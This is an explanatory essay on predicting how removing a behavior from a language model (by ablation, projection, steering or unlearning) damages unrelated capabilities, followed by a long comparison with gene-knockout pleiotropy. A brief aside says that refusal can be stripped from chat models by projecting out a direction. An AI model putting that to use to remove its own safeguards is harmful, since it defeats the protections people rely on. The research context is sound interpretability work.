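# Predicting when removing a trained behavior will damage unrelated capabilities

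## What it means to remove a trained behavior, and what counts as damage

Training can teach a language model to decline certain requests, flatter users, or recite passages that appeared many times in its training text. Developers sometimes want to remove one of these behaviors, and they have several ways to do it. But the parts of a neural network that produce one behavior often help produce others, so removing it can also damage capabilities the developers meant to keep. The question is whether anyone can predict how large this damage will be and which capabilities it will affect. Geneticists face a similar problem with pleiotropy, where deleting one gene alters several traits, though this is only an analogy.

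In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of OLMo-2, an openly released language model with seven billion parameters, to stop it from reciting its training data word for word. The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4% on one test set. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, accuracy barely changed on the computer science questions (26.1% before, 26.3% after) but fell by about a third on the mathematics questions, from 23.4% to 15.8%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, line for line, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

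The edit would have seemed harmless to anyone who checked only the computer science score. Perplexity, a broader measure that rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased from 19.0 to 22.8, but that increase alone doesn't show that the model got worse at arithmetic.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Training sets the model's weights, which stay the same whatever text the model processes. The activations are the numbers the model computes for each new text. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Later layers therefore work from the sum of what earlier layers added, so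 a change at one point can disturb much of the later computation.

Many behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the residual stream. The usual way to find one is to collect prompts that bring the behavior out and prompts that suppress it, record the residual stream at some layer for both groups, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the behavior's direction, written v below. It also captures any other differences between the two groups of prompts, which may include length or topic.

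A direction that separates two sets of texts also may not control the model's behavior. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviors, including concision and refusal, in three open models. They then tested whether steering a model along each direction changed the corresponding behavior. It did for between 47 and 52 of the 67, depending on the model.

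### Four kinds of removal

The bluntest method is to ablate, or switch off, the parts of the model that seem to produce the behavior. A part can be an attention head (a unit that moves information between token positions), a single neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates sets of these features to test whether a model's written reasoning depends on them.

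Projecting out a direction leaves every component in place and deletes one dimension of what they communicate. If h is the residual stream at some point, the operation replaces it with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

where h·v measures how far h points along v. The subtraction takes away exactly that much. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies this to capitulation, the habit of giving way to a user who objects. It repeats the projection at three points in every layer, so that no layer can write the direction back. (Researchers strip refusal from chat models with the same operation.) The projection also altered the models' first answers, so the comparison had to keep to questions that a model answered correctly both with and without it.

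Steering is a related method that adds a fixed multiple of v to the residual stream, or subtracts one to suppress the behavior. Projection leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along v, but subtraction shifts every activation, even where the behavior was absent, and can push the component along v past zero, towards the opposite behavior.

A weight edit changes the model permanently, as in the OLMo-2 case. Knowledge editing, which rewrites a particular fact, belongs here too. Unlearning reaches its end by further training. The developer supplies a forget set, holding what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, holding what it should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use three methods that show how loosely the word fits:

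- Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, and presses hardest on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set alone while driving the weights as far as possible from their starting values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set texts towards random targets and holds its activations on retain-set texts where they were.

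A researcher can specify an ablation, a projection or a direct weight edit exactly before making it. For unlearning, the researcher can specify only the training procedure in advance, and the final weights depend on the data, the number of steps and the random seed. Predicting the damage from unlearning therefore requires some prediction of how training will change the weights.

### Behavior, capability and damage

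A capability is what a model can do, and a behavior is what it regularly does. Test scores measure a mixture of the two. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When asked to complete statements about unrelated people and things, the altered model more often left blanks or placeholders, and more often gave people the wrong roles. The wrong roles look like lost knowledge. The blanks may also be lost knowledge, or the model may have learned not to answer, in which case a different prompt could bring the answers back. An accuracy score counts blanks and wrong roles alike as failures. The effect was mild, and the comparison found no difference on prompts about personality and values.

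A side effect is any change outside the target, and only some side effects are collateral damage. When Merullo and colleagues applied their edit to an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels, accuracy on new images improved from 67.0% to 71.7%. Other changes are harder to classify. In one of the models that Ong and colleagues studied, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, which a medical user might want and a novelist might not. Measurement can establish that a behavior went up or down, but whether that is damage depends on what the developer wanted to keep.

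Side effects can also appear in behavior that tests don't measure. Pope and colleagues made ten small factual edits to Llama 3, including one about Tirana, the Albanian capital. The model's scores on a yes-or-no personality test hardly changed, but its free-form writing kept drifting to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR.

### The prediction problem

Let M be the unmodified model, R a planned removal, and M_R the model that R would produce. For each task j in a long list, the change is

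Δ_j = (score of M_R on j) − (score of M on j)

The problem is to forecast Δ_j for every j without running M_R. The forecaster may use M's weights, its activations and answers on ordinary text, and a description of R. Ong and colleagues pose nearly the same problem for steering. They treat methods that use measurements from earlier interventions as reference points, because a developer with a new model will not have those measurements.

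Forecasting damage is useful because testing for it can take a lot of generation and grading, and because repairing the failures that tests find can lead to new ones. The full table of effects that Ong and colleagues measured took about 128,000 generated texts per model, each graded on all 67 behaviors. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took the questions that an unlearned model now failed, added them to the retain set, and repeated the unlearning from the start. On harmless questions close to the forgotten material, the share of answers with the lowest possible grade went from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, then up to 65.2%, then down to 27.6%. A fresh search found new failures every time. They conclude that developers need to know which knowledge is at risk before they begin.

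The same experiments show how much a single score can miss. After RMU unlearning of hazardous biology, accuracy on MMLU, a standard exam across many subjects, slipped from 58.5% to 57.4%. Yet 45.7% of the model's answers to harmless neighboring questions received the lowest grade, where none had before. (The paper's most striking figure, 98.7%, comes from questions that a second model had learned to write because they made the first one fail. It shows that such holes exist and says little about how common they are.)

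An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Removal | Arithmetic | Fact recall | Logic | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |
| B | −12 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| C | +6 | −8 | +4 | −8 | −4 | −2.0 |
| Random ablation, equal in size to B | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Removals A, B and C have the same average. A causes a slight decline that most users would never notice, while B severely damages arithmetic. With fifty tasks instead of five, a 30-point loss on one task would lower the average by 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

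A forecast can try to predict how large a change will be, whether it will be a gain or a loss, or which task it will affect. Getting one of these right does not ensure getting the others right. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is affected, since some behaviors shift no matter which behavior is steered. The direction of the shift depends on the particular pair of steered and affected behaviors.

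Closeness in meaning to the removed material helps predict which tasks will be damaged for some unlearning methods, but not for others. *RippleBench* (2025) tests this with about 353,000 questions at graded distances from bioweapon-related topics. With one method, accuracy recovers smoothly as the questions move away from those topics, but with two others it drops steeply and stays low at every distance.

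A forecast can also be judged by different standards. The most lenient is correlation, which measures whether tasks with larger predicted losses tend to have larger real losses. Predicted losses of 1, 2 and 3 points correlate perfectly with real losses of 10, 20 and 30, even though they are ten times too small. Held-out variance explained is stricter. It measures how much smaller the forecast's squared errors are than those from guessing the average every time, on cases not used to build the forecast. In practice, the most important standard is whether the forecast leads to the right decision before the removal, such as whether to go ahead or which of two methods to choose.

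Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, applied both the lenient test and a practical one. He steered 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models and counted how many other features each intervention disturbed. His forecasts correlated with that count at 0.61 in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and at 0.63 in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. He then used the forecasts to pick one group of features expected to steer cleanly and another expected not to. In Llama, the "clean" group caused clearly less disturbance per unit of intended effect (0.209 against 0.281). In Pythia, the difference could easily be due to chance (0.682 against 0.707). The forecasts were therefore useful for selecting features in Llama but not in Pythia, even though the correlations were nearly equal. This may be partly because the correlations use the raw count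 of disturbed features, while the selection test divides that count by the strength of the intended effect.

### Equal removal and random controls

Comparing the damage done by two methods is meaningful only if they have removed the behavior to the same degree. A removal that barely works will usually do little harm, so a method can look less damaging simply because it stopped early.

Wybitul and colleagues run each unlearning method at several settings and plot the loss on retained text against the loss on forgotten text. They then compare the loss on retained text at the point where the loss on forgotten text has risen 0.4 above each model's starting value. At that point, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens in the forgotten text is about two thirds of what it was. They also stop training soon after the model does as badly on biology as one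 that never saw any, because further decline would be general damage rather than removal.

One can also hold the damage fixed and measure how much of the behavior each method removes. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with a rival method at similar perplexity, and found that 16.1% of memorized historical quotations remained after their edit and 60.0% after the rival method.

Matching unlearning methods on how much of the behavior they remove changes how their damage compares. Ko and colleagues trained a model with each of three methods until a classifier flagged none of its answers as harmful. The share of answers to neighboring questions that received the lowest grade then ranged from 31.7% to 75.2%. The two worst methods on that measure, at 38.5% and 75.2%, had almost identical MMLU scores. This match is imperfect because a harm rate cannot go below zero, so one method may have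 gone well beyond what was needed to reach zero while another had only just reached it.

Any disturbance of a network might lower its scores, whatever the disturbance removes. Making a random change of the same size tests for this. Ong and colleagues found that random steering directions moved graded scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The median significant side effect of a real direction was 0.20 to 0.25, though that median excludes effects too small to detect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds harder controls, including directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled until they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. None of them produced the intended behavior to any real extent.

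A random-direction control should match the size of the intervention it is compared with. In a space of d dimensions, a random unit direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given vector. That is 0.02 for d = 2,500, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a spread of that size in the cosines between its random directions and the one it studied. This small overlap is harmless for steering, because the experimenter chooses the length of the vector to add. But projecting out a random direction deletes on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length, while projecting out a behavior direction may delete far more, so comparing one random direction with one behavior direction is not a fair test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* addresses the same problem in ablating features by adding randomly chosen features to the control set until their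 combined contribution is as long as the one being matched.

In the invented table, the random ablation lowered the arithmetic score by one point and removal B lowered it by twelve. If both had lowered it by twelve, the size of the intervention would have been enough to predict the damage, regardless of which behavior was removed. Because the gap is so wide, a forecast needs some measure of what the removed behavior and arithmetic have in common inside the model.

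## Pleiotropy: how many traits change when one gene is deleted

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a product, usually a protein. A trait is any observable or measurable characteristic of an organism, such as eye color or blood pressure. To find out what a gene does, geneticists often breed a knockout, an organism in which the gene no longer works, and compare it with normal organisms. If several traits differ, the gene is pleiotropic.

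Phenylketonuria is the textbook example of pleiotropy in humans. People with this disease have a defect in the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase, an enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into another amino acid, tyrosine. Without the enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the body. The loss of this one reaction causes symptoms that seem unrelated, and *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* lists intellectual disability, eczema and pigmentation problems among them.

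Geneticists have made this kind of comparison for thousands of deletions, so they have good evidence on how often deleting a gene leaves unrelated traits unchanged. They have also found that the estimate depends heavily on how they count changed traits.

### How one deletion comes to have several effects

Some proteins have several functions. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) gives the example of serum albumin, a blood protein that binds fatty acids and toxic waste products and helps oxidize nitric oxide. An animal without the protein loses all of these functions.

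A protein with a single function can also have widespread effects, because one effect may lead to the next. The sickle cell mutation makes hemoglobin molecules clump together when they release oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, the bent cells get stuck in the smallest blood vessels, and organs run short of blood. Geneticists call this vertical pleiotropy. In horizontal pleiotropy, the effects do not depend on each other. Mutations that truncate the human gene CryAB can cause both cataracts and a disease of the heart muscle, because the gene is active in both the eye and the heart and seems to have unrelated functions in each.

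How many jobs a protein has is a separate question from whether its effects form a chain, although some papers, including *The dark genome and pleiotropy* (Brown and Lad, 2019), treat them as one. The enzyme made from the yeast gene HIS7 has one job, a single catalytic activity, but losing it disrupts two pathways because the cell uses that activity to make both histidine, an amino acid, and purines, which are components of DNA.

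Zhang describes a way to tell vertical from horizontal effects. Suppose a mutation makes high blood pressure more likely and also shortens life. A researcher can compare carriers and non-carriers who have similar blood pressure. If the difference in life span disappears, the mutation shortens life entirely through blood pressure, and the pleiotropy is vertical. If the difference stays the same, it is horizontal, and if it shrinks without vanishing, the mutation works in both ways. (The comparison can mislead if something else affects both blood pressure and life span.)

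*HOPS*, a study of human genetic variants, points to another sign that one trait affects another. If high LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, then any variant that raises LDL should raise the risk of heart disease, whichever gene it lies in. Horizontal pleiotropy gives no reason to expect this pattern. Checking for it requires many different mutations, while the previous method requires individuals who differ in the intermediate trait, so a single deletion and a list of changed traits are not enough for either.

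### Why a list of defects is not enough

In *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008) tried to infer the number of lost functions from the number of defects. They used data from other researchers, who had silenced genes one at a time in embryos of the worm *C. elegans* using RNA interference, which blocks a gene's activity but leaves the gene in place. Those researchers had found 661 genes whose silencing caused at least one of 45 defects during the first two cell divisions, which take about 50 minutes.

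The average gene caused seven defects, and 57 genes caused 15 or more. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the defects among the genes at random, keeping each defect as common as before, only about one gene reached 15. So the defects concentrate in certain genes, but those genes don't necessarily have many functions. For example, embryos whose nuclei failed to separate properly at the two-cell stage were very likely to have nuclei of the wrong size or shape at the four-cell stage. These count as two defects whether the early one caused the later one, both came from a common fault, or the gene did two unrelated things.

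Zou and colleagues therefore looked for sets of defects that tend to accompany the loss of a function. The original researchers had already sorted most of the genes by hand into 22 functional classes, such as cell polarity, which covers the differences between a cell's two ends. For each of the 18 classes with enough genes, Zou and colleagues identified the defects that were unusually common among its genes and called this set the class's signature. They could then add a gene from outside the class if it showed at least as many of the signature's defects as the original members did on average.

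The polarity signature contains seven defects, as many as deleting a gene caused on average. Deleting a gene can therefore cause seven defects while removing only one function. By a count of classes rather than individual defects, 59% of the genes still had two or more functions, but only 3% had five or more.

A later experiment supported one of the new assignments. The original researchers had classed the gene RGA-3 with genes for the cell's outer layer, but it also matched the polarity signature. Other biologists then found that silencing it together with a related gene moved the boundary between the embryo's front and back regions.

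Some overlaps are harder to resolve. The signature for protein synthesis contains every defect in the signatures of four other classes, including chromosome segregation. Zou and colleagues assigned genes that matched the protein synthesis signature to that class alone. This is sensible because a cell that can't make proteins will fail at much else. But deleting a gene with separate roles in protein synthesis and chromosome segregation would produce the same list of defects.

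### How common broad effects are

The largest body of evidence in mammals comes from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which is knocking out every protein-coding gene in the mouse and running standard tests on each knockout. Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, analyzed 3,268 of these knockouts. No measurements differed significantly from normal mice in 11.3% of the knockouts, one differed in 19.3%, and more than one differed in 69.4%.

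The results of a later count were similar. *Large-scale mouse mutagenesis identifies novel genes affecting vertebral anatomy* (Ibarra-Soria, Webb and Mulley, 2026) reports on 8,539 genes, of which about 17% had no recorded effect, 15% had one, and 68% had more than one. Few deletions had many effects; the median was three and the maximum was 77. The distribution is similarly skewed in yeast. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* cites measurements of 253 traits in which the median deletion affected 7, but a minority of very disruptive deletions raised the mean to 21.6.

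These figures leave out some of the most damaging deletions because Powell and colleagues excluded knockouts that died before weaning. Of the 5,252 knockouts they classified, 1,372 (26%) were lethal and another 519 (10%) were partly lethal, meaning that only some of the animals died. The consortium's own survey of 7,590 genes, *Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities* (Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues, 2021), reports 24% lethal and 9% partly lethal.

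Lethal genes are hard to score because mice that die before weaning can't be tested for traits such as hearing. For these genes, the consortium runs its main tests on heterozygotes, which still have one working copy, and examines embryos that have none. The record for a lethal gene therefore combines the effects of losing one copy with the effects of losing both, which are measured only in embryos and with different tests.

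In *The many faces of pleiotropy*, Paaby and Rockman (2013) argue that genes whose deletion is lethal should count as affecting every trait, since any trait will differ between a living organism and a dead one. Most nonlethal yeast deletions affect few traits, and a small number affect many. Adding the 1,105 lethal deletions creates a second peak in the distribution, at the maximum number of traits. The same rule would raise the share of Powell and colleagues' knockouts with more than one effect from 69% to about 78%. But the rule is only a way of counting these genes, because an animal's death does not show which of its functions failed first or how many functions the gene had.

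### What counts as a trait

Zhang finds no objective point at which two correlated traits become separate. A tree's height and twice its height are one trait, but it is unclear whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms, or of the left arm and left leg, are one trait or two. Researchers usually count each measurement as a separate trait unless it is perfectly correlated with another, which inflates the totals.

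Classifying traits by body system doesn't fully solve this, because some traits, such as tibia length, belong to both the limbs and the skeleton or to other combinations of systems. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues found 139 genes that affected a single trait but counted as affecting two or three systems. Other links between systems are more informative. For example, genes that affect the skeleton often affect body fat too, even though no single measurement in the data belongs to both.

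Counting independent groups of traits, as Zou and colleagues did, is a better approach, though it also has limits. They also summarized the 45 worm defects with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of defects. Capturing 90% of the variation took 33 components, so the defects overlapped but were not just repeated measurements of a few underlying faults.

The number of traits a deletion appears to change depends on which traits are tested. Paaby and Rockman compare two surveys of yeast deletions. When researchers measured 254 features of the cells' shape, more than a third of the deletions affected two or more. When others measured growth in 21 environments, only 5% of the deletions had effects in three or more. The growth survey counted only differences from each strain's growth under normal conditions, so a strain that grew equally slowly everywhere scored zero. A deletion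 can also appear harmless because another gene performs the same function.

The statistical threshold also changes the count. The mouse consortium takes about 153 measurements on each animal and accepts a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. With the usual threshold of one in 20, a knockout with no real effects would show seven or eight false effects. The strict threshold prevents this but misses small effects, especially with the typical group of seven males and seven females.

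Missed effects especially distort counts of pleiotropic genes, because a gene is counted only if the experiment detects effects on at least two traits. If a gene affects two traits and the experiment has an independent 50% chance of detecting each effect, it will detect both only 25% of the time. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes this as a systematic bias against observing pleiotropy. Brown and Lad add that with enough further tests, every gene might turn out to be pleiotropic.

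Zhang considers the claim that every gene affects every trait unscientific, because its defenders can always say that an experiment was too small to find the effect. Paaby and Rockman think the claim could be true and still not matter, because most of the effects would be tiny. A count of affected traits therefore means little unless it states the smallest effect that counts. Zhang suggests measuring the spread of effect sizes across all traits instead. This measure should depend less on how sensitive the tests are. Most deletions in yeast push some traits up and others down, with an average effect near zero, and the spread is wider for deletions that affect more traits.

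### Partial loss

A knockout removes a gene's function completely, but most harmful mutations in nature only reduce it. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* (Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher, 2018) tested whether the two have the same pattern of effects by simulating the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* and of baker's yeast. (Alleles are different versions of the same gene.) The models contain each organism's known chemical reactions and calculate how fast it can produce the components it needs to grow, 50 in *E. coli* and 35 in yeast.

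For each gene, they lowered the maximum rate of the reactions that depend on it from normal to zero, in increments of half a percent. At each increment, they counted the components whose maximum production had fallen by at least 0.01%. For about 20% of the *E. coli* genes that mattered for growth, and 7.7% of those in yeast, partial loss affected the same components as full loss from the start, only less severely. For the others, the number of affected components rose as the gene lost function, typically in about a dozen steps. Because the threshold was so low, the components added at each step were probably unaffected before then, rather than affected too slightly to count.

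In the simulations, much of the breadth of a deletion's effects came from molecules that many pathways share. When the yeast model had an unlimited supply of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, more than half of the pleiotropic genes affected fewer components when deleted. Catalyzing several reactions explained little of the breadth. For example, the *E. coli* gene purB makes an enzyme that catalyzes two reactions. Removing the gene reduced 18 components, but blocking just one of the reactions already reduced 16. This was typical of enzymes with several reactions.

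These figures are upper limits, because the models did not let the cell increase any other reaction to make up for the loss. Under that restriction, deleting a gene that mattered for growth affected an average of 20% of the components in *E. coli* and 34% in yeast. When the models let other reactions increase, the averages fell to 9% and 27%.

Real organisms also show differences between alleles. Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues (2025) note in *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal* that when the mouse consortium has several alleles of one gene, they can produce different effects. Paaby and Rockman point out that sticklebacks can't live without the gene pitx1, yet mutations in it have reduced the pelvis in some populations. A mutation can therefore change one thing an essential gene does and leave the rest working.

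### An analogy with ablated networks

None of these geneticists studied neural networks, so applying their findings to an ablated model is only an analogy. Suppose ablating an attention head stops a model from flattering users but also lowers its arithmetic and coding scores. The coding score may have dropped only because the code involves arithmetic, which would be vertical damage. A researcher could test this by keeping the head ablated and restoring the activations that carry the arithmetic to their values in the intact model. If the coding score recovers, the damage was vertical. This test is more direct than comparing people with similar blood pressure, though the researcher must first find the right activations.

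If the head does two separate jobs, a more precise removal, such as deleting one direction from its output, might stop the flattery without harming the arithmetic, much as the stickleback mutations leave pitx1's other functions intact. If flattery and arithmetic rely on the same operation, as the two pathways rely on HIS7, a more precise removal within the head won't separate them. If the head supplies something that most later layers use, as most of a cell uses ATP, removing the head could damage many capabilities that have nothing else in common with flattery.

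A model that produces only gibberish after an ablation resembles a lethal knockout. It fails every test, so we learn little about which capabilities shared parts with the removed behavior. But leaving such cases out of a survey would make ablation look safer than it is. An ablation with no measurable effect is also ambiguous, because other parts of the model may be able to do the same work.

Benchmarks have the same counting problem. If a model lost only one skill, such as the addition that the edited OLMo-2 got wrong, its scores could drop on ten sets of word problems and be counted as ten losses. The simulations of partial loss also suggest caution with methods whose strength a developer can adjust. Steering at full strength might damage coding even if steering at half strength does not, so a developer would need to measure the damage at several strengths.

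The analogy is weakest on timing. A knockout mouse lacks the gene from conception, and its body can adjust as it grows. An ablated network suddenly loses a part it had during training, so it is closer to the simulated cells that could not compensate. Unlearning continues to train the model, so the remaining parts have some chance to adapt. If networks behave like the simulated cells, damage measured right after an ablation will overstate the damage that would remain after further training.

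## Which properties of a gene predict how widely its deletion is felt

Deleting a gene can change anywhere from no detectable traits to dozens. Geneticists have looked for properties that predict how many, and the main candidates are how well the gene tolerates natural mutations, how many tissues use it, and how many other proteins its own protein interacts with. All three correlate with the number of traits changed, but they predict averages over many genes much better than the result for any one gene.

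### Evolutionary constraint

Harmful mutations tend to disappear from a population because the animals that carry them leave fewer offspring. If few mutations survive in a gene, animals probably can't easily do without it, and geneticists call the gene constrained. Powell and colleagues measured constraint in 16,609 mouse genes, using DNA from 67 wild mice. For each gene, they divided the number of variants that alter the protein by the number expected if selection had removed none. They estimated the expected number from variants that leave the protein unchanged, adjusting for how easily different DNA sequences mutate.

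Mice missing a more constrained gene differed from normal mice in a larger share of the tests. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match between the two orderings. It rose to 0.70 when Powell and colleagues counted only broad categories of traits, which suggests that the pattern isn't just due to constrained genes affecting many closely related measurements.

Both figures are correlations between group medians. Powell and colleagues sorted the genes into 100 groups by constraint and took the median result for each group. With about 33 knockouts in a group, taking the median removes most of the variation between genes, so the correlation for individual genes is probably much weaker.

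A separate test gives a better idea of how well constraint works for single genes. It measured how well constraint predicts whether knocking out a gene will kill some or all of the mice before weaning. When only one of two genes has this effect, it is the more constrained one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the misses have known causes. *Brca1* and *Brca2* are among the least constrained tenth of mouse genes, yet mutations in the human versions cause hereditary cancer. The cancer usually appears in adulthood, and selection has little effect on a mutation that causes harm after the carrier has had offspring. Short genes cause a different error because they have so few expected variants that finding none may be due to chance.

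Researchers can calculate constraint before anyone makes a knockout, since it requires only DNA sequences. But it predicts a knockout's effects because many animals have already carried mutations in the gene, and selection has removed the harmful ones.

### Expression and interactions

A gene is expressed in a tissue when the cells there make its product. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, compared expression with pleiotropy in four datasets. One covers inherited human diseases, one covers mutant mice, and two come from large studies of common genetic variants in people. They called a gene highly pleiotropic if it was in the top quarter of its dataset by number of associated trait categories.

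The typical highly pleiotropic gene was active in 30 tissues in the disease data and 27 in the mouse data. Genes with no recorded effect were typically active in one tissue or none. Highly pleiotropic genes also had more interactions and more known functions, as these medians show:

| | Human disease data: not pleiotropic | Human disease data: highly pleiotropic | Mouse data: not pleiotropic | Mouse data: highly pleiotropic |
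|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 42.5 | 127 | 45 | 101 |
| Biological processes the gene takes part in | 7 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Disabling variants found in people, relative to the number expected (upper estimate) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The last row shows another measure of constraint, where a lower value means that selection has removed more variants. A measure based on how little a gene's sequence has changed across distantly related vertebrates did not distinguish the groups.

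The relationships were weaker for common variants. There, highly pleiotropic genes were active in only nine tissues and did not have a significantly different number of protein interactions from other genes. Common variants mostly either do nothing or change how much of a protein cells make, whereas the disease and mouse data mainly record the loss of a working gene. A property that predicts the effects of deleting a gene may therefore not predict the effects of reducing its expression.

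A gene's known function can be a poor guide to how widely altering it affects the cell. In *Systematic genetics and single‐cell imaging reveal widespread morphological pleiotropy* (2020), Mattiazzi Usaj, Sahin and colleagues altered 5,292 yeast genes and photographed four structures involved in endocytosis, the process by which cells take in material. Altering 1,623 of the genes visibly changed at least one structure, and about half of these genes affected more than one. Only 18% of the 1,623 had a recorded role in endocytosis or the cell's internal membranes. Others worked in DNA repair or RNA processing. As a group, the 1,623 genes had unusually many interactions and were more likely than the other genes to have a human counterpart.

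### Why deleting a hub is often lethal

The most thorough debate about connectivity is over whether it predicts that deleting a gene will be lethal, rather than how many traits the deletion will affect. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) mapped 2,240 known interactions among 1,870 yeast proteins. About 21% of the proteins with five or fewer interactions were essential, meaning that yeast can't live without them. Among proteins with more than 15 interactions, about 62% were essential, though there were only about a dozen such proteins. The correlation between the number of interactions and the fraction of essential proteins was 0.75, which again describes groups rather than single genes.

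Jeong and colleagues thought that hubs matter because they hold the network together. When they removed the most connected proteins in a simulation, the paths between the remaining proteins quickly became longer. Removing proteins at random had little effect.

He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed a simpler explanation. If a few interactions are essential, so that yeast dies when it loses either of the proteins involved, then a protein with many interactions is more likely to take part in at least one of them, wherever it sits in the network.

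They estimated how many such interactions there are from a map of 7,356. In 807 of them, both partners were essential. When they rewired the map at random, keeping each protein's number of interactions the same, the average was only 592.6. They attributed the difference to essential interactions, which would make up about 2.9% of the total. They also estimated that other causes make 12.6% of proteins essential, regardless of how many interactions they have. The probability that a protein with k interactions is essential is then

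P = 1 − (1 − 0.029)^k × (1 − 0.126)

This gives about 15% for a protein with one interaction and 35% for a protein with ten. The formula matched the data up to ten interactions, beyond which there were too few proteins to test it. For 1,952 proteins that were missing from the map because they had no known interactions, it predicts that 12.6% are essential, and the real figure is 11.9%.

Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested both explanations on several maps of yeast interactions and rejected them. Removing essential proteins broke up the network about as much as removing nonessential proteins with equally many interactions. It should have broken up the network more if hubs were essential because they hold it together. In one map, the largest connected piece kept 51.9% of the proteins after the removal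 of essential proteins and 50.4% after the removal of nonessential ones.

He and Zhang's formula failed a different test. It assumes that essential interactions are distributed at random, so if two proteins don't interact, whether one is essential should not help predict whether the other is. One map had 1,849 pairs of proteins that did not interact but shared at least three partners. In 1,135 of these pairs, both proteins were essential or neither was, while the formula predicted about 945.

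Zotenko and colleagues concluded that whether a protein is essential depends on the group it belongs to. Large groups of closely interacting proteins carry out some of the tasks yeast needs to survive. In one map, for example, a group of 107 proteins helps build ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, and 88 of the 107 are essential. Members of such groups have many interactions because the groups are large and dense. Between 76% and 85% of the hubs inside these groups were essential, depending on the map, compared with 13% to 35% of the hubs outside them.

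Part of this gap arises because they chose groups with many essential proteins. To check how much, they randomly reassigned which proteins counted as essential, keeping the essential proteins' numbers of interactions the same, and chose the groups again. In these randomized maps, 25% to 51% of the hubs outside the groups were essential. The real percentage was lower in every map, so the choice of groups does not explain the whole gap.

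Later work, including Song and Singh's *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules* (2013), also treats essentiality as a property of groups. *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the modular architecture* found that genes whose products belong to many protein complexes are no more likely to be essential than genes whose products belong to few. This fits Zotenko and colleagues' explanation, because belonging to several groups need not matter if the cell can survive without any of them.

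The original correlation may also be partly an artifact, because biologists study essential proteins more and so find more of their interactions. The correlation was weak in the one map that came entirely from a systematic screen for direct contacts, though that map covered only 400 proteins.

### When broad effects don't matter

Even an accurate count of a gene's effects can fail to show how much the gene matters. In *The limitations of phenotype prediction in metabolism*, Yubero, Lavin and Poyatos (2023) simulated 5,000 yeast cells with different amounts of each enzyme and calculated each cell's growth rate. When they looked for the genes whose enzyme levels best predicted growth, they found 32 with a sizable influence.

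They also gave each gene a pleiotropy score, similar to the counts in Alzoubi and colleagues' simulations. The score is the number of growth ingredients, out of 43, that the cell can't make as much of when the gene's enzyme becomes less effective. Only a few of the 32 influential genes had unusually high scores, and many genes with high scores had little influence on growth.

The score failed because it counted every ingredient equally, but only some ingredients limited growth in the simulated medium. Deleting a gene can reduce the maximum output of many ingredients without slowing growth, provided the cell can still make enough of each. By looking at each ingredient separately, Yubero and colleagues could identify those likely to limit growth, including certain amino acids and cell membrane components.

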